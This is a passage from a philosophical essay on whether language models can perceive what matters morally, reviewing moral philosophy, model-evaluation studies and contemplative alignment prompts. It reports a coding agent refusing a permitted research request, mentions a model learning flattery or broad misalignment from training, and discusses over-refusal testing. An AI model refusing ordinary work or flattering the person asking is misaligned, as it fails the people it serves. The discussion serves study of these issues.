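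That still may not amount to caring. Zare thinks that emotional character needs three things that current models lack: a body whose regulation gives the system something of its own at stake, enough continuity for emotional episodes to add up to a history, and a sense of self that ties this history to lasting values. These conditions plausibly describe how human character develops, but she admits that her analysis may be incomplete. The second condition seems too strict for caring, because a man with severe amnesia can be tender towards his wife all afternoon and remember none of it by the evening.

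Continuity makes a practical difference to judgement. On the bus home, the chaplain may still be thinking about the mother, realise that she kept asking about her son at the time of day when he used to ring, and go back in the morning with a better idea of what to say. A model usually stops working on the daughter's problem once it has answered her. Developers could have it reread the conversation the next day and write to ask how her mother was. Rereading might reveal something it had missed, and developers would not need to settle whether it cared.

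## Moral perception and judgement that no rule captures

Reexamining a situation helps only someone who can recognize what matters in it. One tradition in ethics holds that moral skill consists mostly of this ability to perceive situations correctly, with principles playing a smaller part. If this tradition is right, a model could have learned every moral principle and still judge badly. A critic who argues that symbols alone are not enough must still show that text cannot teach this kind of perception.

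### Seeing what matters

Aristotle thought that general statements about how to act hold only for the most part. He observed that anyone can get angry, but that it is hard to get angry with the right person, at the right time and to the right degree. He thought no formula could determine how much anger is too much, and left that judgement to perception. He also remarked that young people can become good at geometry but not wise about conduct, because such wisdom comes from experience of particular cases, and a critic could make nearly the same argument about language models.

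Iris Murdoch gave the best-known modern example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A woman thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife vulgar, noisy and childish, but behaves beautifully towards her. Then she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, thinks again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as simple, spontaneous and youthful. Her behaviour does not change, but Murdoch thinks she has done moral work by attending more fairly to the young woman.

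Murdoch adds that the young woman may have emigrated or died. The mother-in-law therefore sees and hears nothing new about her, and improves her view by finding better words for what she already remembers. So "moral perception" in Murdoch's sense does not always need new contact with the person perceived.

Lawrence Blum separated perception from judgement more sharply in 1991. In his example, John and Joan are sitting on an underground train, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her but doesn't notice that she is uncomfortable, while Joan does. If asked whether one should offer a seat to a person who is struggling, John would say yes at once. His judgement is sound, but he doesn't use it here because nothing he notices raises the question. Blum also thought that someone could be perceptive about one kind of thing, such as discomfort, and blind to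 another, such as a racial slight.

### Why McDowell thinks virtue has no code

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as having a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he calls "a sort of perceptual capacity". This takes more than gentleness, because a kind person has to be able to tell whether the important fact is that one person will be upset or that another has a right. So kindness includes fairness, and McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single sensitivity.

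McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. The party will be fun, but the friend is in trouble and would welcome company, and the good person sees the friend's need as the fact to act on. McDowell doesn't think she applies a rule that ranks friends above parties, because on another evening the friend might be better left alone. Nor does she always weigh the reasons on each side. When a situation calls for courage, he says, the danger is "silenced" as a reason for leaving. For the moment it gives a brave person no reason to leave, not even one that other reasons outweigh.

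McDowell thinks that if someone tried to write all this down as rules, however subtle, cases would always turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. He supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. No finite run of correct answers could have ruled this out. McDowell infers that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a human nature and a way of life, and so find the same things similar, rather than because they have a rule in their heads.

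One reply is that McDowell makes codes look hopeless by asking too much of each virtue. If kindness never leads anyone to act wrongly, then a rule for kindness has to cover everything else that might matter. But if kindness only supplies one reason among others, a fairly short rule might capture it, and the difficulty lies in codifying how to weigh the reasons.

The argument counts against a machine that applies a moral code, but it also gives a reason to doubt a language model that learned from examples, since the model does not share our way of life. It might agree with us on every case we check and then diverge on a new one, as in the 1,004 example. GPT-4 diverged in somewhat this way when it judged that poking someone an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose is safe. However, language models learn from people's writing, which contains a great deal of evidence about what people see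 as similar.

### When a reason changes sides

Jonathan Dancy went further than McDowell, arguing that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, a view called particularism. The pleasure an event would give people is usually a reason to hold it, but a crowd's pleasure at a public hanging makes the hanging worse. A generalist can reply that the real reason was always innocent pleasure, which always counts in favour of an act. Dancy would expect this revised principle to have exceptions too, and the dispute is then about whether the revisions ever end.

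A checklist with fixed weights cannot represent the hanging properly. If it adds 1 point for pleasure and subtracts 2 for suffering, a hanging that nobody watches scores −2 and one that delights a crowd scores −1, so the crowd's delight raises the score. A very small neural network can do better with one extra unit, H, which is 1 when pleasure and suffering are both present and 0 otherwise. The score is then pleasure − 2 × suffering − 3 × H.

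| Event | Pleasure | Suffering | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A free concert | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hanging that nobody watches | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| A hanging that delights a crowd | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Adding pleasure now raises the score of a harmless event by 1 and lowers the score of a hanging by 2. In a real network, training on labelled examples adjusts the weights until some unit, or more often many units together, does what H does, without anyone designing it.

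In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that human moral knowledge takes this form. He thought that a child who meets many examples of lying, sharing and bullying develops prototypes, which are regions in the space of the brain's activity patterns. On his account, a person sees an act as bullying when the activity pattern it produces falls in the region for bullying. People know more than they can say, on this view, because a region in a space with so many dimensions has no short description. Andy Clark largely agreed but thought Churchland had neglected language. People who disagree about a case use rules and arguments to draw each other's attention to features they have missed, and Clark considered this joint work part of moral skill. McDowell's view is compatible with this, since he says that a well-chosen description can bring someone to see a case differently.

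Marcello Guarini tested the idea in 2006 by training a small network on very short cases of killing and letting die, such as a killing in self-defence or for money, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. He gave the network no moral rules, and it could classify cases it had not seen. But he still argued that principles best explain what people do when they notice that two of their verdicts conflict and have to find the difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts.

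His cases came with the motive and the outcome already picked out, so the network did not have to identify them. The experiment still shows that a system can sort moral cases without applying an explicit rule, but it does not show that no rule exists. H can be stated in words, as the rule that pleasure in suffering makes things worse. And a language model is a finite program, so one that always judged well would be a code of a sort, though it would contain billions of numbers and be no use to a person deciding what to do.

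### Anthropic's bet on judgement

With its constitution for Claude, Anthropic is betting that judgement will work better than rules in practice. The version published in January 2026 replaced a list of separate principles with long explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away, so it keeps some firm ones for especially high-stakes matters, such as helping to make biological weapons. It prefers judgement for most other things because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee.

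The document also gives a reason related to character. Suppose developers train a model to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might learn more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. This worry is plausible because, in experiments, training on insecure code corrupted a model's whole character.

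Anthropic does not fully trust Claude's moral perception. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgements, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

In his Cosmos Institute article, Lazar argues that developers of AI agents have little choice but to rely on the agents' judgement, because agents meet too many kinds of situation for anyone to list the right behaviour for each, and any set of instructions will need interpreting. He suspects that Anthropic's approach is one reason its coding agent worked so well in late 2025. When he asked for help finding people who wanted to get round unjust rules, OpenAI's Codex simply refused, whereas Claude explained its reluctance and agreed to help once he had answered its concerns. This is one person's experience of two products that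 differ in many ways. Anthropic's constitution is also made entirely of words, so if this approach works, it will be because written explanations can shape what a model treats as important.

### Whether cruel acts have anything else in common

It is cruel to pull the wings off a fly, to read a child's diary aloud at dinner, or to taunt a dying woman by telling her that her son has forgotten her. These acts have almost nothing physical in common, and a surgeon who cuts into a patient does more visible damage than any of them without being cruel. "Cruel" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Some philosophers think that thick concepts are "shapeless", meaning that nothing unites the cases except the evaluation.

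The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out the argument that McDowell built on this idea. His opponents hold that a word like "cruel" combines a description, which settles what the word applies to, with an expression of disapproval. If so, an outsider who saw nothing wrong with cruelty could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks she could not, because she would have a list of past examples and no idea how to extend it. Bernard Williams, who accepted the argument, said that an anthropologist must at least imagine sharing a community's outlook to predict how its members will use such words.

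R. M. Hare replied that the outsider could simply observe how the old cases resemble the new ones. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a compromise in which "just" means roughly that a distribution is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without specifying which. An outsider would then fail, as McDowell says, because she would have to make value judgements to work out which features count. But the word would still have a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

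For decades this dispute was about an imaginary person. For anyone who thinks that language models value nothing, they are closer to a real example. Delphi's judgements already matched people's in most new situations, though they were mostly plain verdicts such as "wrong" and "okay". If current models can apply "cruel" to new cases roughly as people do, there are three ways to explain it.

One possibility is that McDowell was wrong and cruel acts do share a pattern in their non-moral features. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that they must, because people learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then agree about new cases, which would be inexplicable if the examples had no pattern. The pattern might be too complicated to state, but a network with billions of weights could still learn it.

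A second explanation is that the model has taken on the outlook, at least as Williams's anthropologist does. To continue a story in which a woman is outraged by another character's cruelty, the model has to work out what would outrage her.

The third is that a language model's training text already expresses the outlook. McDowell's outsider has to start from neutral descriptions, whereas the model starts from millions of sentences in which people who do care about cruelty use the word alongside "heartless" and "how could you". How the model groups acts therefore depends partly on people's evaluations of them.

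The third explanation of how models learned the word seems the most likely. It weakens the first, because the success of a model that learned from evaluations isn't evidence that evaluation is unnecessary. To test Hare's claim fairly, researchers would have to train a model on text with every evaluation removed and then show it a list of acts labelled "cruel". That would be very hard, since so little human writing is neutral. The second and third explanations are compatible, since a model could have taken on the outlook by learning from text that contains evaluations.

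None of the three supports the claim that text can't teach a thick concept, because either nobody needs the outlook, or the model has it, or text conveys enough of it. The earlier worry about cruelty that hardly anyone has condemned in writing still applies.

### Do models notice what matters?

It is easier to call an act "cruel" once somebody has pointed it out than to notice the act among everything else going on. Kilov and colleagues in Lazar's group tested this in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and some ordinary people to list the morally relevant features of short cases, weigh them, and reach a conclusion. For each case they kept the best of several human answers. Nearly 600 other people then compared answers in pairs without being told which came from a model.

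The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The second used 12 new cases, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant detail added by the researchers. They estimated β for each model, with people's answers set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to a person's is 1 / (1 + e^−β), so a β of 0.33 means 58%.

| Model | Preferred on noticing, published cases | Preferred on noticing, new cases |
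|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference from people |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference from people | 45% |

On the new cases, no model was reliably better than people at noticing morally relevant features, and three of the six were worse. The models did as well as people at connecting reasons to features and at reaching clear conclusions. This pattern of intact judgement and weaker perception is what one would expect from Blum's distinction. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than anyone else.

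The irrelevant detail may not be the cause, because the two experiments used different cases and the new ones also differed in other ways. The published cases may have been in the models' training data. The judges may also have been responding partly to style, and most of them lived in North America in the first experiment but in Britain in the second.

In the follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 generate 1,000 cases covering family life, work, public institutions and the treatment of outsiders. They then made noisy versions of the cases by adding irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history, or a short emotional anecdote. Eight models from 2026, set to reason at length, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. A separate program turned the features into vectors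 and measured how similar the two lists were.

The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 out of 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The noise had therefore changed the content of the lists fairly little, though it often changed how many features a model listed. A tiny model with half a billion parameters did far worse, and sometimes its two lists were no more alike than lists for unrelated cases. Lazar says that noticing what matters in written cases "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may be too blunt.

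This score is probably a blunt measure. Suppose a model lists eight features for the clean case. With the noise added, it finds close matches for seven, at 0.88 each, but misses the eighth, whose nearest match scores 0.60. The average is (7 × 0.88 + 0.60) / 8, or about 0.85, which is typical in the study. Yet the missing feature could be the one that should have decided the case, like the daughter's passing remark that she has not slept since Sunday. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same vague list every time would score perfectly.

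The follow-up also used easier material. The researchers accepted a case only if it had roughly as many words that a dictionary links to morality as other words, and they favoured the clearest examples. The earlier experiment had removed such language. The follow-up also compared each model with itself rather than with people, so anything a model missed in both versions did not count against it. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Newer models are probably less easily distracted, but the follow-up does not show that they notice as much as people do when the wording doesn't point to what matters.

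### Distraction that changes the verdict

The emotional anecdotes came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Earlier experiments, in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, inspired the study. The researchers put a short story, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell, before a moral question and measured how the probabilities of the model's answers changed.

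Some of the questions were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. When an unpleasant story preceded the question, the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral option fell by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of this drop had little to do with emotion, because no model did more than 9 points worse after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did letting one of them reason before answering.

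Three differences explain most of the conflict with the follow-up. Shaw and colleagues mainly tested models with three or four billion parameters, and found smaller effects in GPT-4.1, the one large model they included. The models also had to answer the easy questions almost immediately. Most importantly, the study measured choices, whereas the follow-up measured which features a model listed. A model could list the same features after a story about a foul smell but weigh them differently, in which case both results would be correct. Acuity includes weighing features as well as noticing them, so a good adviser needs more than a stable list.

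### Whoever wrote the case has already looked

The researchers themselves raise a more basic objection to all these tests. Any real situation can be described in endless ways. In an appendix to *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues list what the writer of a typical test case does before a model sees it. The writer leaves out the weather and the furniture, chooses verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake, and ends with a question about what to do. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. Lazar thinks that whoever reduces a real choice to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the noticing.

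Adding irrelevant details only partly answers this, because somebody has still put the important facts in the text. In Blum's example, the sentence "a woman is standing with two full shopping bags, and she looks uncomfortable" contains everything John missed. The real test of his perception is in the carriage, where he has to notice these facts himself.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the carriage example, with 1,853 questions about clips from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to balance helping against staying safe. Models chose the best next action from five options and then the best justification. People got both right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

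Four models also answered the questions from a written description of the scene in place of the video.

| Model | Both answers right, from a description | Both answers right, from video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.7% | 45.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote the descriptions, did nearly three times as well with the video as with its own descriptions, so it could use details of the scene that its descriptions left out. This is good evidence that descriptions lose information needed for moral judgement. It is weaker evidence for Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that language cannot convey that information, since a better observer might have written a better description. Another model, o3-mini, scored 41.5% from the same descriptions, higher than GPT-4o scored with the video.

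The researchers found that fewer than a quarter of the errors were failures to recognise what was in the scene. Most came from misjudging which behaviour was appropriate. But this classification doesn't account for the kind of perception Blum describes. John recognises the woman and her bags but misses her discomfort. A model that did the same might count as having seen correctly and reasoned badly.

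The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were shown one frame per second without sound, and everyone who checked the answers was American. The multiple-choice format is another problem, because a model can tell from the five options what kind of thing to look for. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that people often disagreed with the supposedly correct answers, which tended to neglect safety.

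*NoRA* therefore offers no answer options. A model watches about five seconds of video and must propose actions, state the visible facts, and say which facts support which action. Annotators prepared reference answers for 190 clips, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each, and GPT-5.4 annotated another 1,230. The overall score for a clip is the cube root of the product of three scores between 0 and 1, for actions, facts and supporting reasons, so a model can't make up for missing the facts by guessing a plausible action.

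GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.385. Models usually did best at stating facts and worst at finding the range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the camera wearer has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised badminton but missed the outstretched hand, and proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net.

The low score of 0.385 measures agreement with the annotators, not the share of good decisions. Three people who each gave quick answers for 30 of the clips scored 0.257 for their choice of action, while the models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the full set. Li and colleagues warn that the conditions were too different for a proper comparison. Still, the result suggests that the models' low scores are weak evidence that they see less than people do.

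Even with video, people have already done some of the noticing for the model. The camera wearer has turned her head towards something, and the annotators have picked the seconds when a decision is needed. Lazar suggests a harder test, which is to give a model the full records of AI agents at work, where something morally relevant is known to have happened, and check whether the model finds it unaided. In a hospice, the model would have to notice the mother clench her hand once in a whole night's recording from a camera in the corner of the room.

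## Insight without words or concepts

A nurse who sees the clenched hand may know what it means before she puts it into words. Some writers think that the deepest moral knowledge is always like this, and that words can lead someone towards it but never express it. This is the strongest form of the need premise. If nothing can represent the missing knowledge, better cameras and fuller descriptions won't supply it. This view is easily confused with the weaker claim that people can think about each other without using language.

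### Thinking about others without language

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with large eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered them both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no preference when the shape had no eyes and did not move by itself, so they weren't simply drawn to upward pushing, and they seemed to be judging others before they could talk.

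The result has not held up well. In 2025 a collaboration called ManyBabies 4 reported a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents, with 567 infants in the final analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.3% of infants. When the thing on the hill was an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The hill experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that infants prefer helpers, though they may do so in some of the different scenes other researchers have used, or may start to do so when they are older.

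Adults who have lost their language provide better evidence. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson describe people with severe aphasia, usually after a stroke, who can barely produce or understand a sentence. Some of them can still do arithmetic, work out what caused an event, and tell what another person believes. In one common test of the last ability, the patient knows that a container holds something unexpected and has to set that knowledge aside to judge what a newcomer will think is inside. Brain scans of healthy people fit this, since the areas that process language show little activity during such tasks.

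But these patients had used language for decades before they lost it, and it may have helped them learn to think about other minds. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found in 2009 that the first users of a new sign language in Nicaragua did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers, who had more signs for thinking and knowing. The older signers had few such signs, and they improved as they learned more.

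The aphasia evidence also proves less than a critic of language models might want. A patient who knows that the newcomer is mistaken must have something in his mind that stands for the newcomer's belief, so he is still using representations, though not words. A language model also computes with vectors, not words. The evidence shows that moral thought might not need language while it is going on, but not that it needs anything a model must lack.

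### Seeing through the division of self and other

Contemplatives go further and claim knowledge without concepts as well as without words. The Buddhist term is prajñā, usually translated as "wisdom". Buddhist texts traditionally describe it as coming from hearing the teachings, reasoning about them, and meditating. A model might get a good deal from hearing and reasoning, so the critic's case depends on what meditation adds.

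In Mahayana Buddhism, prajñā is above all insight into emptiness, the idea that nothing, including the self, has a fixed essence or exists independently of everything else. Contemplatives also speak of non-dual awareness, in which experience no longer divides into someone who is aware and something she is aware of. Krägeloh and Berryman (2026), in *Can AI Facilitate Genuine Nondualist Understanding?*, distinguish this state, which may soon pass, from a lasting recognition that the mind itself adds the division. Neither is acquaintance in Russell's sense, since acquaintance relates a subject to an object.

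Language is badly suited to conveying this because naming a thing separates it from everything else. Krägeloh and Berryman suggest describing something you can see until you have nothing left to say about it. They think what remains is the experience itself, which has no parts to list. Words can take a person that far, but Krägeloh and Berryman hold that no conceptual analysis can go further, to whatever allows experience to arise at all.

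It isn't obvious why this insight should make someone kinder. The best-known argument comes from Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk. He argues that you try to prevent your own pain because it is pain, and other people's pain is pain too. If no lasting self owns either, your pain is no more worth preventing than theirs. You already look after your future self, who does not feel what you feel now, and you use your hand to protect your foot even though the hand does not share the foot's pain. In 1998 the scholar Paul Williams objected that pain makes no sense without someone who is in pain, so abolishing the self would also abolish the reason for compassion.

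Śāntideva's argument is made in words, and a language model can follow it. Contemplatives reply that agreeing with the argument changes very little. They say that someone who has seen through the division between self and other responds to another person's pain as directly as she pulls her own hand from a fire.

Contemplative insight could plausibly improve moral perception, because people often overlook things when they are preoccupied with themselves. The daughter may not notice that an old hurt is pushing her towards telling her mother, and a chaplain who is pleased with her own tact may miss that the patient wants her to leave. A person with less self-concern would probably notice more. But insight would then be one remedy for a particular source of error, and many perceptive people have never had it. A model may not have that source of error, though training can give it others, such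 as a habit of pleasing whoever is asking.

### McGilchrist on presence and re-presentation

Iain McGilchrist makes a related case without relying on meditation. In *The Master and His Emissary* (2009), he argues that the two hemispheres of the brain attend to the world differently. On his account, the right hemisphere experiences things as they are present to us, whole, changing and in context. The left "re-presents" them, once they are no longer present, as fixed and separate items that we can label and use. He thinks we need both, but that the left should serve the right and modern societies have reversed this. By that standard, a language model has only representations and no direct experience of what they represent.

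There is some evidence that the right hemisphere matters to moral judgement. In 2010 Michael Miller and colleagues tested six patients whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, wholly or partly, to treat epilepsy. When the patients answered aloud, which relies mostly on the left hemisphere, they tended to judge acts by their results and ignore intentions. In a 2017 study co-authored by Hamlin, one such patient watched films without words, and his right hemisphere judged by intention. So a hemisphere with little language can apparently make a fairly sophisticated moral judgement.

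This falls far short of supporting McGilchrist's larger claims. Neuroscientists accept that the hemispheres differ, but most tasks use both, and the differences are usually of degree. When the neuroscientist Michael Spezio compared McGilchrist's account with meta-analyses of brain imaging in 2019, he found little support for it. The philosopher A. C. Grayling had already objected that brain science was not nearly detailed enough to support conclusions about whole cultures. The split-brain patients' left hemispheres also lacked information about intentions, which text can convey.

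McGilchrist could give up the neuroscience and keep the contrast between presence and re-presentation. Most people can recognise the difference between being with a dying woman and going over her case. But the neuroscience was supposed to be evidence that presence is a separate way of knowing, which no amount of re-presentation could replace. Without it, the contrast describes what a model is missing but does not yet explain why the model's advice would be worse.

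### A model that can explain what it has not seen

Language models discuss this kind of insight fluently. In May 2025, ChatGPT wrote a dialogue between a Zen master and a language model in one of Krägeloh and Berryman's conversations with it. The master asks whether the mouth moves though no one speaks, and the model answers, "There is speech, but no speaker." When asked for its true nature in one word, the model stays silent, and the master calls this better than most monks. The next day Claude, playing a Zen teacher, answered a student's questions with its own, then told him to stop talking and go back to his breathing.

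Krägeloh and Berryman call this "simulated understanding", and their case for the name is fairly strong. Zen literature contains a great many such exchanges, silences included, so a network trained on it could produce another without undergoing anything like awakening. A scholar who has never meditated could write one too. They also argue that insight comes partly from years of frustration with a question that has no answer, and a model replies in seconds. They worry that people who get their answers from a model will skip that struggle too, though they say researchers have not yet tested this.

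ChatGPT added that an AI "lacks the lived awareness" that completes the path. That is poor evidence for their view, because the model would have learned to say so from the same literature. The line about speech without a speaker is no better as evidence against it, because something can lack an ego without having seen through the self, as a stone does.

So a model can very probably explain contemplative insight without having it. The question for moral judgement is whether the explanation can guide that judgement in some of the ways the insight would.

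### Four principles in a prompt

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building AI around four Buddhist principles. Mindfulness means continuously watching one's own reasoning for bias and harmful aims. Emptiness means treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality means not treating oneself as fundamentally separate from others, and boundless care means wanting to relieve the suffering of all beings. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a system that saw the world this way would behave well without needing rules to restrain it.

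Their experiment was much more modest. They gave GPT-4o 100 prompts from AILuminate, a set of requests designed to draw out harmful answers, and placed written instructions around each one. GPT-4o also marked the answers out of 100.

| Instructions | What they asked the model to consider | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | That beliefs and goals are provisional | 64.7 |
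| Prior relaxation | Its own biases, and the harm an answer could do | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | Any harmful impulses in its reasoning | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | That harming others harms the whole | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | How to relieve suffering | 71.6 |
| All four principles | All of these | 74.7 |

The combined prompt raised the average score by 15.3 points. Scores under each condition typically varied by about 16 points around their average, so the effect size, Cohen's d, is 15.3 divided by 16, or 0.96. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

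The scoring makes that figure hard to interpret. Harmfulness counted for only 20% of the total, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40%. If those three marks alone had each risen by 38 points, the total would have risen by 0.4 × 38, or 15.2. The whole improvement could therefore have come from answers that sounded wiser without being safer. A prompt that asks for compassion will presumably produce a compassionate tone. The judge was also the same model that wrote the answers.

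Emptiness is the nearest of the four to prajñā, and its prompt was the only one that made no reliable difference. The prompts that worked all mentioned harm, suffering or compassion, so GPT-4o was probably responding to ordinary moral instructions phrased in Buddhist terms. Laukkonen and colleagues did not test a plain request to be kind and careful, or a role such as the "selfless philanthropist" that Phelps and Russell (2025) assigned to GPT-3.5, so their results cannot rule this out.

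A later version of the paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, added the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. This version reported that the contemplative prompt increased cooperation with a d of more than 7. A d that large usually means that scores within each group hardly varied, as can happen when a program plays almost the same way every time.

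The developer Shimo, in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, ran a similar experiment on three small models and got effects of 1.11, 0.18 and 0.32. He ran each model only once, so the figures are rough. In one game, Qwen 2.5 faced an opponent that betrayed it in all 20 rounds. With the contemplative prompt, it cooperated in 19 of them and lost by 96 points to 1. The model acted on the compassion in the prompt without taking account of its opponent. Laukkonen and colleagues call helping without understanding the situation "dumb compassion", and their principles are supposed to prevent it.

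Better evidence comes from Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They tested eight newer models on 300 requests for dangerous scientific information, with and without a 171-word contemplative prompt, and had another model judge only whether each answer was safe. Three models were nearly always safe without the prompt. The other five gave safe answers to between 36% and 72% of the requests without it, and to many more with it. A model can become safer by refusing everything, so the researchers also gave most of the models 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With the prompt, the models refused only slightly more of these.

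Telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helped clients evade taxes also produced many more safe answers, but unlike the contemplative prompt, it made the model refuse harmless questions. So the contemplative prompt had a more useful effect than making models wary. It is less clear whether that effect was contemplative. Elsewhere in the study, two copies of the same model talked to each other for 60 messages, and in four of seven models the conversation drifted into meditative and mystical language. Models generally gave safer answers after such conversations. But one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also became safer after a conversation that had begun with an arithmetic problem.

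All these interventions consisted of words. Laukkonen and colleagues say they are seeking "functional analogues" of the principles, which might work even if the AI experiences nothing. If contemplative prompts do improve conduct, a written description of what insight is like, or of how a wise person behaves, can give a reader who has never meditated some of the practical benefit. That would count against the no-substitute premise. It would not show that the model had the insight, and someone could still believe that the description leaves out the most important part.

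Requests for dangerous chemistry also have little in common with the daughter's letter. Mental-health advice is closer to it, and in *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) describe a system they are building that could test such prompts on that kind of advice. They have not yet finished the part that handles prompts.

### Whether contemplative practice makes people better

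The need premise also implies that people who have cultivated wordless insight should behave noticeably better than the rest of us, since it treats such insight as the source of the best moral judgement.

Some experiments are encouraging. In 2013 Paul Condon and colleagues sent 39 people one at a time into a waiting room, where each took the last empty chair. A woman then came in on crutches, wincing, and the actors in the other chairs ignored her. Among those who had just completed an eight-week meditation course, 50% gave up their seat, compared with 16% of those still waiting to take it. The situation is very close to Blum's example of the woman with the shopping bags. Meditation may have helped people to notice the discomfort of the woman on crutches, or to act on it once they had.

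The evidence as a whole is weaker. Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil combined the randomised trials in a 2018 meta-analysis. Meditation moderately increased compassion and empathy but had no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection with others. Compassion increased only when one of the trial's authors had taught the meditation, or when the comparison group had been on a waiting list. That pattern suggests that enthusiastic teachers and participants' expectations produced much of the increase. Kreplin and colleagues rated none of the trials' methods as strong.

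In later experiments, meditation sometimes made behaviour worse. Michael Poulin and colleagues reported in 2021 that a short mindfulness exercise made people who saw themselves as closely tied to others more willing to volunteer, but made people who saw themselves as independent less willing. The following year, Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues found in eight experiments with more than 1,400 people that concentrating on the breath reduced people's guilt, and with it their wish to make amends to someone they had wronged. People who meditated on kindness towards others were more willing to make amends than those who concentrated on the breath. As with the prompts, the moral content of the meditation seems to have mattered more than the stillness.

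A contemplative can fairly object that eight weeks of breathing exercises, let alone 15 minutes, is not prajñā. That objection applies less easily to two further kinds of evidence. In 2018 Shaun Nichols and colleagues asked Tibetan monks, lay Tibetans, Hindus and Americans about the self and death. The monks denied most firmly that a lasting self exists, but they also feared death most and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that a stranger could live longer. The study did not include highly experienced meditators, so these monks may have held the doctrine without having the insight. It does show that people can believe they have no self and still be attached to it.

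The other evidence comes from teachers whom their own traditions regarded as highly realised. Sogyal Rinpoche wrote *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying*, which many hospice workers have read for its advice on sitting with the dying. In 2018 a law firm that his organisation had hired to investigate concluded that he had seriously abused some students physically, sexually and emotionally. Joshu Sasaki, a Zen master in California, groped and harassed female students for decades, according to a council of senior Zen teachers. During Japan's war in China, the Zen master Harada Daiun wrote that marching and shooting on command expressed the highest wisdom.

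A few scandals don't show that contemplatives behave worse than other people, since every profession has them. But they count against the idea that compassion follows naturally from insight. Defenders usually answer that such men lacked real insight, or had wisdom without compassion. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the traditional image of wisdom and compassion as the two wings of one bird. But if a person can have wisdom without compassion, seeing through the self is not enough to make anyone good, and compassion needs another source as well. If the men had no insight, then many experienced people failed to notice for many years.

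### Checking an insight that nobody can state

Ordinary moral claims are open to argument. If a chaplain says that the mother should not hear the news tonight, a colleague can ask why, and may then point out something the chaplain has missed. An insight that can't be put into words seems impossible to question in this way. One person might be certain from such an insight that the mother should be told, and another that she should not, and neither could give the other a reason to reconsider.

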